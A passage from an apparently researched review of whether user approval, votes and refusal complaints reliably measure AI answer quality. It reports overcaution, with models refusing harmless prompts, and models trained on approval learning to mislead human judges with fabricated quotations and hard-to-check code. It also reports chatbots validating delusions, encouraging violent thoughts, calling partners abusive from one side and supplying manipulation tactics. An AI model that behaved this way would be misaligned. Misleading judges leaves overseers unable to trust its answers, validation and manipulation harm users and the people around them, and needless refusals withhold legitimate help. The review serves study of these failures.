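Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability, and the adjusted one was not a better measure. So the data don't support the idea that voters were fooled and that the adjusted ranking is the true one. Bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete, so part of what the adjustment removes may be real quality. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

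Their data also can't show whether readers who spend longer on an answer care less about its appearance. Bold text had a much weaker association with winning in conversations of several turns, while the association for vocabulary was about the same. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who vote after one answer. The best evidence that presentation alone can change a judgement of accuracy is still the accidental experiment that Chen and colleagues studied, in which visitors were more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

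### Judging difficult answers against the clock

The wrong answers so far were ordinary mistakes that happened to sound good, but a model trained to please raters could learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge two models' answers before and after such training.

One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether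 a program solved a problem correctly, and they could write tests and run the code. In both tasks, people earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a general reward model built from about 39,000 votes on LMArena. The other used a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. In a pilot, people had relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average.

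| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specialised reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of human judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. Much of it came from people approving wrong answers far more often after training, as the false positive rate in the last row shows. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the specialised reward, people's judgments were less accurate than chance.

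The researchers looked for simpler explanations. Between 71 and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible judges can't account for the results. The judges also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

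Training changed the answers. Before it, the reading model's arguments often started out defending one option and drifted into supporting the other, which made errors easier to notice. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, with more plausible invented evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and the judge wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Programs written after training were more tangled, with fewer of the small named functions that make code easy to follow, so judges relied more on tests.

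Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, which counted only whether the reading answer was right or whether the program passed every test in the dataset. People then judged the models' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. The models became correct more often, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose much less than it had before. But overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, the reward had not improved the arguments, so people found them unconvincing and often chose "not sure". A company that compared the models by approval could therefore have preferred one that had become more persuasive over one that had become more accurate.

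### A dispute about the training

This result is from 2024, and the models were small even then. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems in how the models had been trained. The code had cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that for 86 to 88% of the questions, the shortened passage no longer contained enough information for a reader to answer. The reward models saw no passage at all, only the question, the options and the model's argument.

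Under these conditions the reading model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not measure whether it did, so the reading model could improve only at sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and used a reward model that wasn't given the story, accuracy was barely better than guessing. So the missing text explains much of why the original model didn't become more accurate.

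Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because hurried human raters can't check long documents either. That fairly describes many raters, but the original paper didn't mention the cuts and presented the training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model could see the text it was answering questions about.

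The criticism is mostly about how the misleading answers were produced. It doesn't undermine the finding that people who had the passage, three minutes and a financial incentive approved up to 70% of wrong answers when the arguments were good. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part, so their results don't show whether people would have caught more of the repaired model's mistakes.

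This criticism applies less strongly to the programming result, but it still applies. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with these faults corrected.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some later evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top score of 5, a large increase. On a test called Marketplace, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results don't show that the evaluators believed anything false, so they are weaker evidence about missed errors than the false positive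 rates above. Researchers still need to measure those rates for newer models with human judges. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but that alone doesn't show how easily people notice the mistakes that remain.

### How firmly people hold a preference

Someone who overlooks an error may still have a definite preference, but some recorded preferences are weakly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with choice blindness, a method from psychology. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

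Wu asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI responses, 20 times each. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected. It didn't show the other response, so participants had to rely on memory. They pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

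One participant compared explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the explanation the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Such cases were less common than the 91% figure for unreported swaps suggests. Wu had AI models sort participants' reasons by which response each fitted, then checked the results by hand.

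| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

In about a third of the cases, people still remembered what they had liked, even though they didn't object to the swap. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine participants who never reported a swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. The 21% whose reasons fitted the swapped response are the clearest evidence that people had adopted a choice they hadn't made.

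The experiment shows that a rater's explanation is a poor check on their vote, because some people will sincerely justify whichever response they are shown. A company that keeps only votes with a written reason would not screen out these cases. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. To test that, Wu would have had to give people the same pair twice and see whether they chose the same response.

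How much people care about the choice also matters. Wu notes that in earlier experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. The workers in this experiment compared short, unfamiliar texts that answered someone else's question, and many of the pairs may have been close. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Preferences about answers that affect the user's own life may well be more stable.

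### When people catch mistakes

Lack of time is one obvious reason people misjudge answers. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people produced the answer key with no time limit. Individuals who had three minutes misjudged about two in five answers, even before the model's training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, since a group usually does better than one person, but three minutes is little time to read 5,000 tokens and check an argument.

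Some people on voting sites vote without taking the time to read the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site that ran for four days, online and at an academic conference on language models. The site counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it discarded all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. This filter removed 394 of 1,685 votes (23%), though the share of hasty votes may be lower, because some votes were removed only for coming from the same browser as others. In a second round, about 9% failed. Such a check can show that a voter had time to read, but not that they looked anything up.

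Real, relevant expertise should also help. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. Those who expected to get more than half right were not significantly better than the others at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. But these were ordinary online participants rating their own knowledge, so the result is better evidence about self-assessment than about experts. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge LMArena votes, the experts agreed with one another somewhat more than with the voters, but they also had more time and a search engine.

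*SciArena* (2025) collects votes on answers about scientific literature. Its organisers consider votes from a broad, non-expert public inadequate for such technical questions, so they began with 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and who together cast 20,832 votes. Recruiting experts is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't by itself measure how many more errors they catch.

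People are best at noticing a wrong answer when they can test it instead of only reading it. If a program crashes, the user finds out by running it, however confident the explanation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, incorrect programs the model wrote before training typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Judges also knew where to look for common faults, such as code that would crash by reading past the end of a list. They approved about 30% of the wrong programs, compared with more than 40% of the wrong answers on the reading task. The tasks and judges differed, so the gap can't be attributed to testing alone.

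Tests only catch the errors they cover. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first one the judge wrote. Overall, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). Tools that help raters find less obvious errors could make their verdicts track correctness more closely. Without such tools, a judge who has run the code and seen it work may reasonably approve a wrong program.

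## Do people thank a model for help that does harm?

People thank a model for harmful help when they miss an error in it, but also when the help is exactly what they asked for. A user might ask for a message that ends a friendship, send it as written and thank the model before the friend replies. The message may harm the user, who later regrets losing the friend. It may also harm the friend, if its accusations are unfair.

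The user's thanks are much weaker evidence about harm to the friend than about harm to the user. People know a lot about their own lives, so their opinion of personal advice is worth something, though it may change once they see the consequences. But even a year later, the user could still be pleased with a message that did the friend lasting damage.

### Beliefs, judgements and actions

The largest study of harm to users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic. It examined real conversations with Claude for disempowerment. People are disempowered, in the paper's sense, to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. "Values" here means lasting principles, not passing preferences.

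Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A model could distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgements by pressuring them to rank economic needs above the environment, against their own values. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment that they submit even though it doesn't express their position.

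This standard covers harm to users but leaves out much of the harm to others. For example, someone who deceives a friend while thinking clearly and feeling no guilt isn't disempowered under it. The researchers also screened out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they think a model shouldn't empower such users.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compared it to a doctor's ability to mislead a patient about the illness and the treatment, whether or not the doctor ever does. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, and confirming a delusion was severe. For value judgements, a user who regularly asked the model to decide what was right or wrong was a moderate case. For actions,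 a user who handed over many decisions in different parts of life was a severe case.

Severe potential was rare. Among about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, it appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, users actively sought these answers, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the reply with little resistance.

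### Approval before and after the consequences

Sharma and colleagues studied users' reactions in a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. 79.8% of the ratings were positive. They compared this baseline with the ratings of conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

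| What was distorted | Approval where there was potential for distortion | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The low ratings for actions are easy to understand, because some users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and ended relationships, moved home or confronted the supposed conspirators. As far as they could tell, Claude had helped them discover the truth, so they had no reason to give it a low rating.

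But the split comes partly from how the researchers identified these cases. They treated regret as a sign that an action or judgement had gone against the user's values, and they acknowledge that people who express regret will tend to give low ratings. Beliefs have the opposite problem, because the researchers counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" among the signs that a user had adopted a false belief. The result for value judgements is the weakest, because the researchers never found a real example to check that classifier against, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million conversations.

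The split therefore shows that users rate a conversation lower when they recognise that it harmed them, but not that they usually recognise it. Someone who regrets a message but never returns to the chat leaves no sign of it, and any thumbs up they gave earlier still stands. Asking users to rate the conversation again later might catch some of these regrets, but it wouldn't catch false beliefs that users still hold.

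### Other explanations for the high ratings

Users' liking for distortion is only one of several possible explanations for the above-baseline approval of conversations with potential for distortion. Another is that the ratings and the classifications may refer to different things. A user rates a particular reply, but the classifiers judged the whole conversation leading up to it. For example, someone could spend forty messages collecting verdicts on their partner's character, then ask for a recipe and give that reply a thumbs up.

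The users also saw no alternative reply, and they might have liked a more careful one even more. This is less likely for personal disputes, because people in the experiments on flattering advice rated agreeing replies higher than less agreeable ones. Those experiments don't show whether users would prefer more careful replies on the many other subjects in the Claude sample.

The classifiers make mistakes too. In a check on 350 ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same severity level as a human labeller 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level matters because a conversation rated moderate instead of mild is added to the group with potential for distortion. If such errors were random, they would mostly make any difference in approval look smaller than it is.

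Some of the extra approval may come from a systematic bias in how the researchers defined the group. They instructed the belief classifier to treat it as a sign of severity if the user rarely pushed back, and as a sign of safety if the user kept questioning the model. People who accept what a model says are presumably also more likely to press thumbs up, whatever the quality of the answer.

Timing could also contribute. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the year, especially after May. The researchers compared them with a single baseline for the whole period. If all these conversations had taken place between June and October 2025, when positive ratings averaged about 83%, they would have scored three points above the baseline even if users had rated them no differently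 from other conversations. Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area they examined.

Even with these caveats, a company that watched only its thumbs ratings would have had no warning of these patterns. If users had noticed the patterns and disliked them, approval should have fallen below the baseline, and it did not.

### What a preference model rewards

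Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would score disempowering replies higher than the alternatives.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the model to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. A smaller model, instructed to validate users and give them orders, wrote ten replies to each conversation. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

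The preference model picked the best reply from a random selection of these. Its preferences make no difference when there is only one reply to pick from, and they affect the result more as the selection grows. The share of disempowering picks should therefore rise with the size of the selection if the model favours disempowerment, and fall if it disfavours it. In fact, the share changed little. For comparison, the researchers simulated one model that always picked a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided them.

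This preference model didn't have the strong leaning toward disempowering replies that the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it sometimes selected one when a better reply, by the researchers' standard, was available.

The researchers' examples raise doubts about that standard. In one, a tired user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the AI to "just decide for me". The reply they classed as disempowering told the user to stop, eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply gave much the same advice, but added that the user knew their own situation best and asked what sounded more doable. The preference model gave the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the first reply about 73% of the time. They may well be right to, since another question is of little help to someone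 who is hungry and has a deadline.

Another example is closer to the harm users reported. A user has drafted a message to a roommate about late bills and is having second thoughts. The higher-scoring reply says to send it, while the other asks what the user is worried the roommate might say. Urging someone to act despite their doubts could lead to the kind of regret that appeared in the real conversations, but it could also help a timid person raise a fair complaint.

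Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judging was noisy. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best", and sometimes its verdicts differed for no apparent reason. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers chose them to provoke disempowering replies. The test is evidence about what the preference model fails to discourage, but it can't show how often real users come to harm.

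### Warm conversations that ended badly

Evidence of actual harm comes from a much smaller group. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm or whose families had reported it. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel.

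During the chats, all of these users expressed friendship or a similar bond with the chatbot, and one thanked it for being the "best mental lab partner". After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. A company that measured success by friendly replies and continued use would have counted many of these conversations as successes. The logs show that users can be affectionate during a chat and still come to serious harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often warm conversations end badly, because the researchers recruited people who had come to harm.

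In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases by the paper's main count, although one passage gives 17%. It discouraged violence in only about 17%. A user may be sincerely relieved and grateful that someone has finally listened, but that gratitude isn't evidence that the people they were angry with were safe.

Everyday advice can also affect people outside the conversation. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships on that basis. In some conversations about dating, it supplied manipulation tactics and the messages to send. Some ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response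 Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* raised a similar worry, that constant validation can make people feel justified in cutting others off.

Sometimes people are right to cut others off. If a user's partner was abusive, a blunt reply may have protected the user and deserved their thanks. But the user may have thanked the model just as much if the partner was not abusive and the reply harmed both partners.

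### Praise for meeting improper requests

In these conversations the harm was mostly unintended. Other users want something a model shouldn't provide, and praise it when it complies. Liu and colleagues found this while looking for user feedback in two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from the website that became LMArena, which people often use to test models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and is closer to everyday use.

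The researchers sorted each message after a user's opening request into six categories: praise, four kinds of complaint or correction, and no feedback. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and used GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't very accurate, for the larger analysis. When they tested it on the fully hand-labelled conversations, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, and it missed about two thirds of the actual praise.

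The researchers then took 1,000 prompts from each collection whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. They used an automatic tool to measure how toxic the prompts' language was. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read these prompts, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it.

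The examples found by reading are better evidence than the average toxicity scores. So many labels are wrong that a slight difference in toxicity could have other causes. Toxicity is also a poor measure of whether a request is improper, since a harmless horror story may contain plenty of toxic language and a polite request for dangerous help may contain none. The examples show that some users give this kind of praise, but the researchers don't report how many.

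Many of the prompts in LMSYS came from users trying to "jailbreak" the model, which means talking it out of its safety rules. These users praised the model to encourage more harmful help. A model reads the earlier conversation before each reply, so praise can work as an instruction to continue in the same way. Such praise could help a company detect misuse because it shows what the user wants, but it isn't evidence that the model should have complied.

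Praise in WildChat seemed less worrying. The prompts that led to it had the highest average score on a scale that rates qualities such as specificity and creativity. Liu and colleagues suggest that users may have been praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests, but their detailed scores make creative writing seem a more likely explanation. Prompts that led to praise scored much higher than random prompts on creativity (0.55 against 0.24) but lower on specificity (0.17 against 0.24) and technical accuracy (0.13 against 0.22). If much of the praise was for creative writing, the user's enjoyment is a reasonable standard for judging that work.

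The researchers also used the feedback to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method made answers that had drawn praise more likely and those that had drawn complaints less likely. The other methods trained the models to imitate new answers by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. GPT-4 graded both tests.

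| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encouraging praised answers, discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

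Training directly on praise and complaints improved Mistral but did little for Vicuna, and Mistral improved far more by imitating a stronger model's answers to random prompts. Training on answers that took the content of complaints into account gave the best results on short questions, but did worse on long ones than training on the other new answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often express wishes the user had left out of the request. A model that learns to guess such wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. Neither test measured whether the models had become more willing to meet improper requests, so the experiment doesn't show that praise had this effect.

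### Finding out what the thanks were for

Many people thank a model because it helped them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) draws on close observation of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable, which often mattered more to them than concerns about accuracy. They may be right, but people can also feel more capable while acting on a false belief. To tell the difference, a company would need to know what happened next, such as whether a job application succeeded or whether the user could now do the task.

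People may also thank a model out of relief. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people through a month of conversations with AI. A model that sought a relationship with them improved their mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The benefit shrank with repeated use, and the model did not improve people's psychological and social health.

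Following a model's advice doesn't prove the advice was good either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but they were no better off in the long run.

Sometimes a person only wants relief. If someone asks for help calming down before bed and then sleeps well, the help worked. But a calmer evening is little evidence of success for someone who wanted to repair a marriage. To interpret users' thanks, a company would have to know what they came for and how they were doing weeks later. It would also have to compare them with similar people who hadn't used the model, because people tend to ask for advice when things are at their worst, and many would have recovered anyway.

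Attempts to steer a model are easier to spot because the evidence is often in the conversation. One user in the logs wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which may be praise, politeness or a hint that the answer was incomplete. The messages before and after it would help show which. If the model has just broken a rule and the user follows the compliment with a request for more of the same, the praise is probably a tactic. The praise doesn't show whether the rule was a good one.

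A company could know everything about a user's motives and still not know enough to judge help that may have harmed someone else. Suppose the user who ended a friendship was honest, calm and still grateful a year later. To judge the message the model wrote, someone would still have to find out whether its accusations were true and how it affected the friend, who may never have used the product.

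## What does anger at a refusal show?

Someone who asks a model for help and doesn't get it is usually annoyed, whatever the reason. If a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account and the model declines, that is a correct refusal, and the user's thumbs down is false disapproval. If a court interpreter asks for a translation of a victim's statement and the model declines because the text describes an assault, the interpreter is right to complain. This is over-refusal, which means declining a request that should have been met. If a user asks when a small museum opened and the model replies that it doesn't know, that is an abstention, and the user's annoyance is fair only if the model could have given a reliable answer.

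A thumbs down looks the same in all three cases. Researchers also tend to call all of these responses refusals, although lacking an answer and withholding one raise different questions.

### When a model can't answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 everyday questions each, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers, with one prepared response to each question. Some responses were correct, some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and some were abstentions, which said only that the model was unable to answer.

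The researchers divided people into five groups. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. In one group of each pair, the model also said it had abstained because it hadn't found enough relevant information or because it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining responses were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the actual answers on a similar scale.

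| Response | Average satisfaction | Average perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 3.8 | About 3.9 |
| False answer | About 3.0 | About 3.1 |
| Abstention with a reason, two in 18 | 1.9 | Not asked |
| Abstention with a reason, four in 18 | 1.4 | Not asked |
| Abstention without a reason | 1.2 | Not asked |

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. The false answers' accuracy rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought these answers were at least partly right. Someone who thinks an answer may well be right has a sensible reason to prefer it to none, so the result doesn't show that people like answers they know to be false.

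The abstentions were also hard to defend. Every question had a known answer, and the researchers ignored difficulty when choosing which ones the model would abstain from. A person who asks whether tap water is safe to drink and is told that the model can't say has some reason to be dissatisfied. The experiment shows how people react when they get no answer, but it doesn't test how they react when a model abstains from a question it can't answer.

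Still, a false answer can be much worse than none. One question asked how to prevent someone from choking during a seizure, and bad advice could injure that person. At the end of the session, participants tended to agree that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average of 4.1 out of 5. They were neutral, at 3.0, on whether they would rather get some answer than none. Their ratings of individual responses gave little sign of these views.

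Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points when abstentions were rare. When abstentions were twice as common, the increase was under 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. Even the group that saw only two abstentions, both with reasons, was slightly less satisfied across all 18 responses than the group that saw none (3.21 versus 3.38).

But the five groups did not differ significantly when participants rated the system as a whole. A company that asked people about the whole session might conclude that abstaining doesn't hurt ratings, while one that collected a rating for each response would find much lower ratings for abstentions. Abstaining also didn't increase trust in the model's other answers, which people rated no more accurate than those of the model that always answered.

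The exception was people who strongly preferred definite answers to uncertainty, a trait the researchers measured with a short questionnaire. They rated the system that never abstained 0.4 points higher than the others. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

### How often models guess

By these satisfaction ratings, a model should always answer. A false answer scores about 3.0 and the best-received abstention 1.9, so guessing pays even when the guess is certain to be wrong. A test can set a different incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, taking one away for a wrong answer and giving nothing for an abstention. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

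*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 50%, so a model does best by abstaining whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores factual recall this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When Artificial Analysis announced the test, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

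The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part, out of all those it did not answer correctly. Leading models now differ widely on this measure. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have rates of 4% in their best settings on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

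Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, because it gets 79% of the questions right. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it must get about 12% wrong. On the remaining 9% or so, it abstained or gave a partial answer. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

A model can give a wrong answer without any internal sign that it is guessing, so the rate doesn't only count bluffs. A low rate is also not enough to make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero. Nahar and colleagues cite an older test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but wrongly declined 57% of the answerable ones, so many complaints about its abstentions would have been justified.

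The scores don't show why some models guess so much more than others. Users' dislike of abstentions is one possible cause. Another is that many standard tests count only correct answers, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Votes against refusals

People react even more sharply when a model refuses a request because it is harmful or against the rules. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

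Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. In ethical refusals, the model declined a request on moral, legal or safety grounds. In technical refusals, which are close to abstentions, it declined because it lacked information or an ability, such as access to current prices. In other responses, it gave a warning but still attempted the task. The classifier agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the responses held back to test it.

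| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won less than a quarter as often as ordinary answers, and they almost never won against an ordinary answer. The penalty remained when Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long the responses were and how closely they matched the prompt. By contrast, users were fairly tolerant of a model that expressed an ethical concern and then helped anyway.

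These votes are weak evidence of whether the model should have refused, because the voter is the person who made the request. If the request was harmful, the voter either wanted the help or was testing whether the model would give it. A user who got what they wanted from the other model also had a reason to vote for it.

Pasch tested whether users were more forgiving of better-justified refusals by running the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and requests about cheating in video games, which suggests many of these refusals were unnecessary.

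Users were slightly more forgiving when the tool had flagged the prompt. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. A vote is therefore only weak evidence of whether the prompt was flagged. Of all ethical refusals, 70% followed unflagged prompts. Pasch's figures imply that this share is about 75% among refusals that lost and about 60% among those that won.

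Even that small shift is evidence only about what the tool flags. The tool might miss a polite request for help with a fraud and flag a harmless story about a murder. To decide which refusals were correct, someone would have to read the prompts and judge what an answer would have helped the user do.

Companies can also use another AI model to judge a response. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do. The disagreement doesn't show which side is right. An AI judge didn't make the request and has nothing to gain from an answer, but its developers have probably trained it to refuse similar requests, so it may favour responses that resemble its own.

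### Users who go elsewhere

A user who dislikes a refusal can also switch to a different model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data in *User preferences for large language model refusals* to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. Their statistical model covers whether a user makes a safe or a risky request and which AI model the user thinks responded better, allowing for refusals.

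The researchers found that proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, gave better responses than open-source models and held larger market shares, but refused more often. Stricter rules at the leading companies let weaker open-source models compete for users who make risky requests. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary models could gain a larger share.

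These market shares are estimates. LMArena visitors don't choose which models answer them, so their votes aren't a record of people switching services. But the analysis suggests why a fall in use is hard to interpret. A company that tightened its rules could lose users with risky requests, even if every new refusal was correct, but it could also lose users with legitimate ones. The total number who left wouldn't show how many were in each group.

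### The same request with different motives

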